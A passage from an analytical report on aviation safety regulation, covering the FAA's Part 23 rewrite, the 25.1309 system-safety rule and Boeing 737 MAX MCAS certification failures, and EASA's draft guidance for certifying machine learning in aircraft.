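| 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| 2025 | November 2026 | 18 |

ASTM issued four updates between the FAA's first two acceptances of its standards. FAA officials blamed the delay partly on an April 2019 decision to reassign the employee who coordinated the reviews, and partly on the extent of the changes. The staffing decision therefore helped delay updates to standards that were supposed to be quick to revise.

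The average gap of about 20 months is still much shorter than the nineteen years between the last two editions of DO-178. The objectives have been fairly stable. The FAA's *Miscellaneous Amendments* (2022) mainly corrected typographical errors and clarified a few words in the binding text of Part 23. The FAA also got the order right for light-sport aircraft, which have separate rules. It accepted the new ASTM standards in July 2026, eight days before the matching certification changes took effect, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*.

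### Promises and results

In 2016 the FAA estimated that the rewrite would cost $3.9 million and bring $27.8 million in benefits, with $17.9 million from greater safety and the rest from lower costs. The FAA had asked commenters for their own data, but none sent any.

Early results on speed were poor. By 28 July 2020, the FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing aeroplanes under the new rules. It was also working on 11 new aeroplane designs but had not finished certifying any. New designs take years to certify, so this alone is weak evidence of delay, but FAA staff and manufacturers also told GAO that certification could take longer than before. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its method. Staff at one FAA office said another applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as under the old rules, because no document showed which ASTM standards met which regulations.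 The FAA published a table showing this in March 2022.

Some reviewers also checked new designs against the old Part 23 to make sure that nothing important was missing. The old rules were no longer binding but still served as the benchmark for safety.

According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, the FAA reported in March 2025 that approval times under the new rules had declined. GAO gives no figures and no comparison with the old system, so this does not show that moving detail out of law made certification faster overall. Reviewers and applicants would probably have become quicker with practice in any case.

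The FAA also reported that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aeroplanes under the new rules. It had promised to reduce these, but the count is a poor measure of delay, because the same questions can now come up when the FAA reviews a company's own method. The 2026 list of accepted methods is meant for traditional aeroplanes, and FAA staff still determine the criteria for electric ones. But one company developing an electric aircraft that takes off vertically told GAO that the new rules had let it pursue certification sooner, and that it would otherwise have started in another country.

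There is even less evidence on safety. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, warned that consensus standards had in one case failed to protect adequately against flutter, a vibration that can destroy an aeroplane in flight. In March 2025 the FAA said that so few aeroplanes certified under the new rules were in service that it would probably be "quite some time" before it could compare their safety with that of older ones. The early safety benefits that FAA staff and manufacturers describe come from individual products, such as electronic displays that replace failure-prone vacuum-driven instruments.

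## The airliner safety-assessment rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

When the FAA rewrote the rules for small aeroplanes, it left the airliner rules, Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, largely unchanged. Most of Part 25 is detailed, but section 25.1309, the system-safety rule behind the software standard, sets an objective and leaves the method to an Advisory Circular. The FAA could have revised that circular whenever engineering practice changed, but the 1988 version stayed in force until 2024. During that time the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed after a failure that Boeing's safety assessment had rated as less than catastrophic.

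### What the rule requires

Under section 25.1309, engineers have to consider "failure conditions", meaning the effects that one or more failures could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The current circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a number for each degree of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Highest average probability per flight hour |
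|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Can be "probable" | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | "Remote" | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | "Extremely remote" | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 1 in a billion |

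The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Engineers call this principle fail-safe design, and in practice it means giving an aircraft a backup for anything it cannot safely lose. The FAA makes exceptions only where the failure is physically implausible or could be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions.

The numbers are guidelines. A manufacturer that calculates a failure probability of three in a billion may still pass, while one that calculates less than one in a billion can fail if experience suggests that the failure does happen. The FAA also reserves the right to ask for more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not achieve compliance.

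Nobody can test an aircraft to such a standard, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Instead, manufacturers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how likely the dangerous combinations are. But according to the circular, calculating the probability of a crew error is not currently feasible. If the crew can recognise the problem and the response does not overload them, the analysis can assume that they respond correctly every time.

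### Where one in a billion comes from

The circular traces the figure to British regulators, who worked it out when they certified Concorde:

1. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
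3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

The calculation is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

All three inputs are rough, and the figure of one hundred conditions was assumed for convenience. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the total that the limit was meant to keep it under. The original Concorde standard set no numerical limit for an individual catastrophic condition because it relied on fail-safe design.

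The FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as something not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. If a type had 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total. One condition at the limit would then have about a 9% chance of occurring, which fits the definition fairly well, but 100 such conditions would cause about nine accidents. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has left them unchanged because aircraft designed with them, together with fail-safe principles, have been acceptably safe in service.

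### Thirty-six years between circulars

The FAA established its criteria for these assessments in 1970. Its first circular on them, the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), appeared on 7 September 1982. The replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), followed on 21 June 1988. European regulators worked with the FAA in the 1980s and had almost the same text. After that the two sides separated:

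| Date | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | FAA asks working groups to update the rules on system safety | |
| 2002 | Draft of a new circular, known as the "Arsenal" draft | |
| October 2003 | | EASA adopts the revised rule and guidance |
| May 2010 | A further working group recommends consistent criteria for all systems | |
| January 2020 | | EASA adopts these criteria |
| December 2022 | FAA proposes a new rule | |
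| August 2024 | FAA issues the final rule (27 August) and circular (30 August) | |

Europe therefore had the main update almost 21 years before the United States, partly because the FAA had to amend a regulation and EASA did not. EASA was also writing the first edition of its certification specifications in 2003, so it had to adopt some text anyway.

Experts also disagreed. According to the FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the working groups proposed inconsistent criteria for latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. Such a failure can leave an aircraft without a backup for many flights. In 2006 the FAA gave the problem to another group, which took four years. EASA adopted the earlier recommendations without waiting for that group and dealt with the inconsistencies later.

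Neither reason explains all of the delay. The FAA took more than 12 years to turn the 2010 recommendations into a proposal, and even EASA, whose procedure is easier, took almost ten to adopt them. The FAA was probably under less pressure to change the rule because it could handle new technology through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety.

Manufacturers could also use the 2002 draft. According to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*, the FAA never formally released it, but both the FAA and EASA accepted manufacturers' proposals to follow it. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a technical commentary, describes the draft as having been in use for over 20 years. The draft gave experienced companies a more modern method, but it was a poor substitute for published guidance, because regulators have to agree to the use of an unofficial draft on each project and outsiders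 may not know that they will.

In 2014, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA provide written guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology, and that the assessments showed a degree of caution consistent with the working group's draft. The FAA responded with the 2024 circular, seven years after it had certified the 737 MAX.

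This case weakens the first claim for layered rules, that the methods can change quickly. Between 1988 and 2024 the European Union adopted a general law on aviation safety and replaced it, while the FAA kept the same non-binding circular. The new circular explains a new rule, though, and when better guidance depends on changing the binding text, it can't appear until that text changes.

### How Boeing assessed MCAS

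Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes how, in each crash, one faulty sensor set off a flight-control function that the pilots could not counteract.

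This function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. The most detailed account of its certification is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA set up this panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board led it.

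Boeing originally added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably in tight turns at high speed. It rated a false activation as hazardous, so the probability of one had to be no more than one in 10 million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the system's probability of failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The panel considered this a misuse of the one-in-1,000 figure, which came from FAA guidance on choosing flight tests and was not a standard part of this kind of safety assessment.

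The hazardous rating also affected the design. If Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic, it would have had to ensure that no single failure could cause one. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Boeing also had not limited MCAS's control of the stabiliser enough to contain the effects of a false reading.

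Boeing's rating depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second for recognising a malfunction and three more before reacting, and manufacturers had come to use these figures as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. A related test of how the aircraft flew with the stabiliser out of position started from three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. Three seconds at the speed of MCAS would have moved it 0.81 degrees.

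The panel found no studies to support the FAA's times. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected the event. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, whereas an airline pilot whose sensor has failed may face several alarms at once without knowing the cause. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

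Boeing found in flight tests that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The tail surface has less effect at low speed, so the software had to move it further. The panel's chairman said MCAS went from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive" one. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it considered high-speed flight the critical case. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software versions, including the one the FAA certified.

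MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Boeing decided that several false activations would be no worse than one because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. This assumption also had a basis in FAA guidance, under which pilots were expected to act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls.

Two other analyses could have exposed the problem. The first examined a worst case in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it never properly examined a false reading from one sensor alone, which is what happened in both accidents. The second analysis was required by the binding rule on modified aircraft, under which Boeing had to assess its changes and anything they affected. The sensors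 fell outside this assessment because MCAS did not alter them, even though a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

### What the FAA saw

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on it, but the information was scattered across documents and went to groups that did not work closely together. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers how the function was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the certification plans to cover the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

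The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. During certification, a description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS.

The panel believed that if FAA engineers had understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. The procedure for unusual features, which had worked reasonably well for other technologies, therefore never started. It can only work if the manufacturer recognises and reports that something is new.

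### Did the aircraft break the rules?

The investigations agree on most of the technical failures, but not on whether the design complied. In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian accident investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. They concluded that, because of these assumptions, relying on one sensor had seemed appropriate and had met the certification requirements. They also found causes outside certification, including a sensor miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of a false MCAS activation left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. The FAA's later review put the single sensor first among the safety issues, followed by MCAS's repeated commands.

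The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

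Congressional investigators were harsher, and the House committee majority staff's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee thought that relying on a single sensor contradicted an FAA requirement and long-standing engineering principles. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* recounts that the report described intense schedule pressure at Boeing and accused the company of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan".

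The technical panel took a position between these, finding Boeing's documents so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether the company had fully shown compliance. The single sensor could comply if a false activation was only hazardous but not if it was catastrophic, so the dispute is mostly about whether Boeing had good enough reasons for its rating.

### Objective, guidance, application or delegation

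A weak objective is the least convincing explanation. The rule required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable and prohibited any single failure from causing a catastrophe, which would have excluded the design if Boeing had rated the failure correctly. However, the objective depends on a severity rating that the manufacturer proposes, so an error in that rating can lower the standard for everything that follows. The separate rule on modified aircraft had a more obvious weakness, because it focused on what had changed and could miss an old part that made a new function dangerous.

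Outdated guidance contributed, but the delay in revising the 1988 circular was probably not decisive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance", but it also found that the circular already described fail-safe techniques that Boeing could have used to improve MCAS. EASA had used the newer text since 2003 and still approved the MAX, though it relied heavily on the FAA's work. EASA had at least recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures, which the company kept as an internal document.

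The evidence against two other pieces of guidance is stronger. The guidance on pilot response times gave Boeing an official basis for a mistaken assumption. The other, a circular on flight manuals, weakened a binding rule. Federal rules require an FAA-approved manual containing the procedures needed to fly the aircraft safely, but the circular let Boeing put most of them in a second manual that the FAA does not approve. Boeing could then change those procedures without asking the FAA.

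The most direct evidence is of poor application. Boeing did not reassess MCAS after making it more powerful. Contrary to its own instructions, it relied on pilots to deal with the hazard before considering whether it could remove it by changing the design. Boeing had also chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry standard for developing aircraft systems, but the panel found many instances where its process did not meet the standard's objectives. To show that its systems were safe, Boeing combined parts of several circulars without following any of them completely, and the panel found no formal record of which parts applied. The panel thought this should have led the FAA to settle the method in writing. A company that can pick parts from several accepted methods may end up with a combination that no regulator has judged as a whole.

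Delegation under commercial pressure helps explain why nobody corrected these mistakes. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. Some were new and had little experience of certification. The panel reported signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing staff who made findings for the FAA, and the FAA had made a formal finding on the problem after its own interviews. These employees also had to try to resolve difficulties inside Boeing before taking them to FAA experts. This is good evidence that conditions were bad for independent judgement, although the panel did not trace any specific MCAS decision to pressure on a particular engineer.

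Commercial influence may have continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Those tests provided new evidence on the assumption about pilots' reactions that had failed.

### The case for delegation

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals and companies, and most other aviation authorities also delegate. The main argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and the regulator can draw on specialists it does not employ. The technical panel accepted this argument and concluded that extensive delegation does not itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved.

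Delegation is also hard to avoid at the FAA's current staffing level. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* counts 63 organisations with delegated powers in aircraft certification at the end of 2025, plus 1,889 individual designees. The FAA's aviation safety branch had 7,477 permanent staff in January 2026. Replacing just Boeing's 1,500 people would enlarge the branch by about a fifth, and many of the recruits would presumably have to come from the industry.

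Delegation also had a good record before the MAX. The panel's chairman noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that US airlines had recorded one passenger death in more than ten years. These figures cover the whole aviation system, so they don't isolate delegation's contribution, but they make it hard to argue that delegated certification is generally reckless.

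A shortage of experts gives a regulator more reason to delegate but also makes it less able to supervise the delegated work. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, the area where Boeing's assessment went wrong. A regulator can leave routine calculations to a company, but it needs enough expertise of its own to recognise which ones rest on doubtful assumptions.

### Reform since 2020

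Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 115 required the FAA to put more emphasis in its guidance on documenting technical details, failure modes and pilot response times, which the FAA did in the 2024 circular. Manufacturers that rely on pilots to deal with a failure should verify that the crew will receive and recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consult human-factors specialists where appropriate, and consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected. These checks address the central error in the MCAS assessment, although the circular still lets an analysis treat a pilot response as certain once the response has passed them.

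The FAA carried out Congress's instruction in the circular in less than four years, while the working group's draft had waited 22 years. The resulting changes came out at the same time, so it is hard to know how much credit Congress deserves. But the FAA did not propose the new rule until two crashes and an act of Congress had drawn attention to the subject.

In *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (Federal Register, 2024), the FAA also proposed that applicants submit certification plans, update them with safety-critical information, and keep disclosing such information after certification. If companies comply, this would help address the scattered and outdated documents that obscured the changes to MCAS.

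The Act also strengthened FAA oversight of the people who do delegated work and addressed interference by their employers. The FAA added these provisions to its procedures for delegated organisations in the 2025 fiscal year, and has hired more engineers to supervise them. The changes were needed, since in 2021 the inspector general had doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*) and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted.

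Boeing never lost its delegation completely. Airworthiness certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is ready to fly, and the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025).

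The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months its findings about production quality had been comparable to Boeing's. It therefore let Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, and said that its own inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The FAA had also raised, from 38 aircraft a month to 47, the production limit it imposed after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024 (Funk, 2026).

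Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment because it let the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own on similar aircraft before handing back the work. But Boeing knew that the FAA was making the comparison and may have been more careful than usual. The results also concern only whether each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. Airways points out that the decision does not concern design approval, the stage at which the FAA and Boeing missed the danger of MCAS. The FAA has not published a similar comparison for delegated design work.

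## Europe's draft guidance for machine learning in aviation

Boeing's engineers could have read the MCAS code and worked out how far it would move the stabiliser after a false sensor reading. Machine learning makes this kind of analysis much harder. Engineers choose a type of model, such as a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights until the model performs well on example data. A network that finds runways in camera images may have millions of weights, and nobody can say which requirement any given weight implements.

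DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace code to requirements, so it does not fit a machine-learning model. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report from EASA's research with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Once training ends, a network normally gives the same output for the same input, but its developers can observe it only on the inputs they try and have to infer how it will behave on the rest.

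EASA has been working on machine learning in aviation since 2020. It began with informal papers, used them in individual certification projects, and is now turning them into formal guidance. It is drafting the technical detail before the binding rules that will refer to it. The FAA did the reverse for small aeroplanes, putting new binding objectives in force before it had accepted any methods for meeting them.

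### From roadmap to draft specifications

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. By the following year it had also completed two projects with Daedalean, one on guiding a landing from camera images and one on spotting other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. It then set out its expectations in a "concept paper". EASA published the first edition in December 2021 to show applicants early what it might ask of them and to provide a baseline for guidance on more advanced systems.

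EASA published Issue 2 of the concept paper, which runs to 283 pages, on 6 March 2024. It extended the guidance to systems that share work with people, but warned that the text was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA also said it did not guarantee that the information would lead to approval. A company that follows the concept paper therefore gets no presumption of compliance.

EASA then began formal rulemaking under task number RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 and call for a general framework for AI, accepted methods and guidance to support it, and then changes to the rules for each field of aviation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the general part for consultation as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07.

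EASA originally asked for comments within three months. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. The second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual fields, had not appeared either. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

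The concept papers have moved faster than most aviation standards, with Issue 2 following the first edition after 27 months. But a concept paper is not an accepted method, and EASA had still not adopted such a method for machine learning more than six years after the first roadmap.

### Special conditions for the first applicants

By May 2023, when it published its second roadmap, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A concept paper has no legal force by itself, but a special condition based on it binds the applicant.

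EASA can also refer to the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, its counterpart to the FAA's issue paper. According to Issue 2, discussions in certification projects will help EASA complete the methods it expects to accept. This lets EASA learn from real designs before it settles on a general method. It also gives early applicants some influence over the evidence their competitors will later have to produce.

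Issue 2 applies parts of the guidance to examples from several fields. Some come from joint work with companies, including Daedalean's landing system and a Boeing automatic taxiing system. Others concern maintenance, such as finding damage in X-ray images. Because EASA had applied the guidelines only partially to these cases, they show how an applicant might organise the evidence but are weaker support for the claim that a finished product could meet every objective.

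### Levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four main levels, three of which it has elsewhere divided in two:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Background data processing |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person receives | Enhanced weather radar |
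| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggested routes |
| 2A | Takes directed decisions or actions under human oversight | Supervised autopilot adjustments |
| 2B | Works with a person on shared tasks, under oversight | Handling several air traffic control tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Fully autonomous drone |

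The examples for Levels 1 and 2 come from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article published on a drone-regulation site. The other examples are illustrations.

A higher-level system is not necessarily more dangerous. A Level 1 display that shows the runway in the wrong place could cause a crash, while a Level 2 system that files maintenance records might do little harm. EASA therefore also adjusts the evidence it requires to a system's safety impact, as it does for conventional systems.

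EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050, according to Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. If those dates hold, EASA will have about nine years between its first draft guidance on Level 3 and the first approval. But the dates are forecasts, and developers may bring usable systems to EASA much sooner.

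### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing code to requirements. It consists of planned actions showing that developers have found and corrected errors in training, and that the model performs and generalises as required. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, describes it as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for ordinary software. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued in its 2021 draft that scrutiny should shift to the data and the learning process.

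Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code and up the other through increasingly complete tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that EASA's W-shaped process extends the V with phases for training and verifying the model. For a network that locates runways, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers specify how accurately the network must locate a runway, and in what conditions.
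2. They collect and label images, check them, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. They choose the type of network and the learning algorithm, and train the model.
4. They check the trained model's accuracy and stability on images that it did not learn from. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model into software that will run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion can change its behaviour, for example if the computer stores the weights less precisely.
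6. They verify the converted model, using the test images they have held back.
7. They confirm that the data and training met the plan, and that the complete system meets the original requirements.

The separate test set serves a similar purpose to independence in DO-178C. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a given test, it may perform well on the test images but badly on others.

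EASA mostly leaves the choice of technique to the developer. As a result, the guidance goes out of date more slowly, but applicants are unsure what evidence will satisfy EASA. Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that how to achieve EASA's objectives is an open question, because EASA does not specify tools or processes.

### Covering the conditions of use

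A model's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to work. For the runway network, these might include distance, height, angle of approach, visibility and the position of the sun. EASA expects the developer to define these conditions and show that the data represent them. The developer must also keep the data sets independent of each other and be able to trace where the data came from.

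Objectives DM-08 and LM-16 in the concept paper deal with gaps in this coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells, or hypercubes, and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditions. If engineers divide each condition into ten intervals, three conditions produce 1,000 cells and ten produce 10 billion. Some combinations cannot occur, such as bright sun at midnight, and engineers can merge cells whose differences don't affect the model. But they have to justify each simplification, and for a camera system they will probably never have data for every remaining cell.

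The grid also contains only the conditions that someone thought to include. If the engineers forgot about snow on the runway, the omission would be like a flawed requirement, because the data could fill every cell and the network might still fail in winter.

### Can a developer put a number on generalisation?

Generalisation means performing well on data that the model has not seen. EASA called generalisation the main challenge in 2021, and its objectives now require what *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* calls "quantifiable generalization bounds". A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model could perform in operation than it did during development. The tools for calculating one come from statistical learning theory.

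The simplest method uses the separate test set. Suppose the runway network gets a proportion *e* of *n* test images wrong. If the engineers drew those images independently from the conditions the aircraft will meet, they can be 95% confident that:

true error rate ≤ *e* + √(3 ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 images and an error rate of 1%, the bound is about 2.2%. That is usable, but making the margin between the error rate and the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images.

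Aviation often needs much lower error rates. If the network makes no mistakes on *n* independent test images, a sharper formula gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n* on its error rate. To show a rate below one in 10 million, engineers would need around 30 million independent images without an error. Frames from the same landing approach are too similar to count as independent.

The airworthiness guidance also sets its limits in failures per flight hour, while the network's errors are counted per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each image had an independent one-in-10-million chance of an error, the aircraft would see one error roughly every 280 hours. The network does not have to meet the limit alone, because the aircraft can compare successive images and check them against other sensors. The safety assessment then has to show that these checks would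 catch the error, and that the other sensors are unlikely to fail in the same conditions as the camera.

Theory can also provide a bound from the training data, before any final test. A basic version depends on *M*, the number of different models that training could have produced:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln *M* + 3) ÷ 2*n*)

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, could take up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms, so ln *M* is about 22 million. With a million training images, the formula adds a margin of about 3.3 to the training error. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. Researchers have found tighter bounds that are meaningful for some networks, but the basic calculation shows why a test set is usually more informative.

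A good test result bounds only the average error rate, so a model with a very low average could still fail every time on one unusual runway. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness for every possible input.

Formal verification offers another approach. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Those networks were small, with five inputs and about 300 neurons each, and the researchers could state precisely what they should do. A network that processes camera images has hundreds of thousands of inputs, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what a runway looks like.

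EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to look for practical methods. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money, according to EASA. The French testing laboratory LNE studied how to assess data, generalisation and robustness with Airbus Protect and Numalis. But EASA acknowledges that the concept papers leave several areas needing further research to identify "efficient and practicable means of compliance", and Werner still considered the question open in 2026. A developer can produce a bound today, but for demanding uses it will probably be too loose to support the safety case without help from the rest of the system.

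### Explaining the model to different people

EASA separates two kinds of explainability. Developers and accident investigators need to understand why a model behaved as it did, so Issue 2 puts this kind under AI assurance. Pilots and controllers need an explanation they can use while they work, which Issue 2 treats as a question of human factors. A pilot on final approach might need only a clear warning that the runway position is unreliable, while an investigator would want the recorded image and the network's output.

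Kairós Aeroespacial's experimental FOR-DEC AI helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that crews can trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Being able to trace the reasoning would be useful if the reasoning displayed reflected how the system reached its output. If it did not, a convincing explanation could lead the crew to trust a wrong answer.

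EASA warned regulators in 2026 that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The MCAS crashes support this warning.

Where the developer cannot explain a model well enough, Issue 2 relies on safety risk mitigation, which means adding protection around the model. For example, a conventional program could reject any runway position that disagrees with satellite navigation. Engineers can certify that program with DO-178C, but the protection depends on how well they anticipate what might go wrong.

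### The legal layers

NPA 2025-07 proposes "detailed specifications" on AI, prefixed DS.AI, supported by accepted methods and guidance material. According to 120magl, one specification requires organisations to set up a process for meeting the others and document the results. Another covers risk assessment, including the severity and likelihood of each hazard. A third requires human-centred design, so users can understand the system and deal with its errors.

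Like EASA's specifications for airliners, these texts need a binding rule above them to have full legal effect:

| Layer | Who adopts it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation, as amended by the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Binding |
| Rules for each field of aviation, which the second proposal will adapt | Commission | Binding |
| Detailed specifications on AI | EASA | Non-binding until a binding rule or a certification basis refers to them |
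| Accepted methods | EASA | Non-binding, but can bring a presumption of compliance |
| Guidance material | EASA | Explanatory only |

Article 108 links the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, to aviation rules. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes certain rules on AI safety components for airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

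The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom, so EASA can turn the Act's general requirements into tests suited to aircraft. EASA expects its proposals to maintain the current level of safety. But anyone who thinks EASA has translated a requirement too weakly will find little in the wording to support their case.

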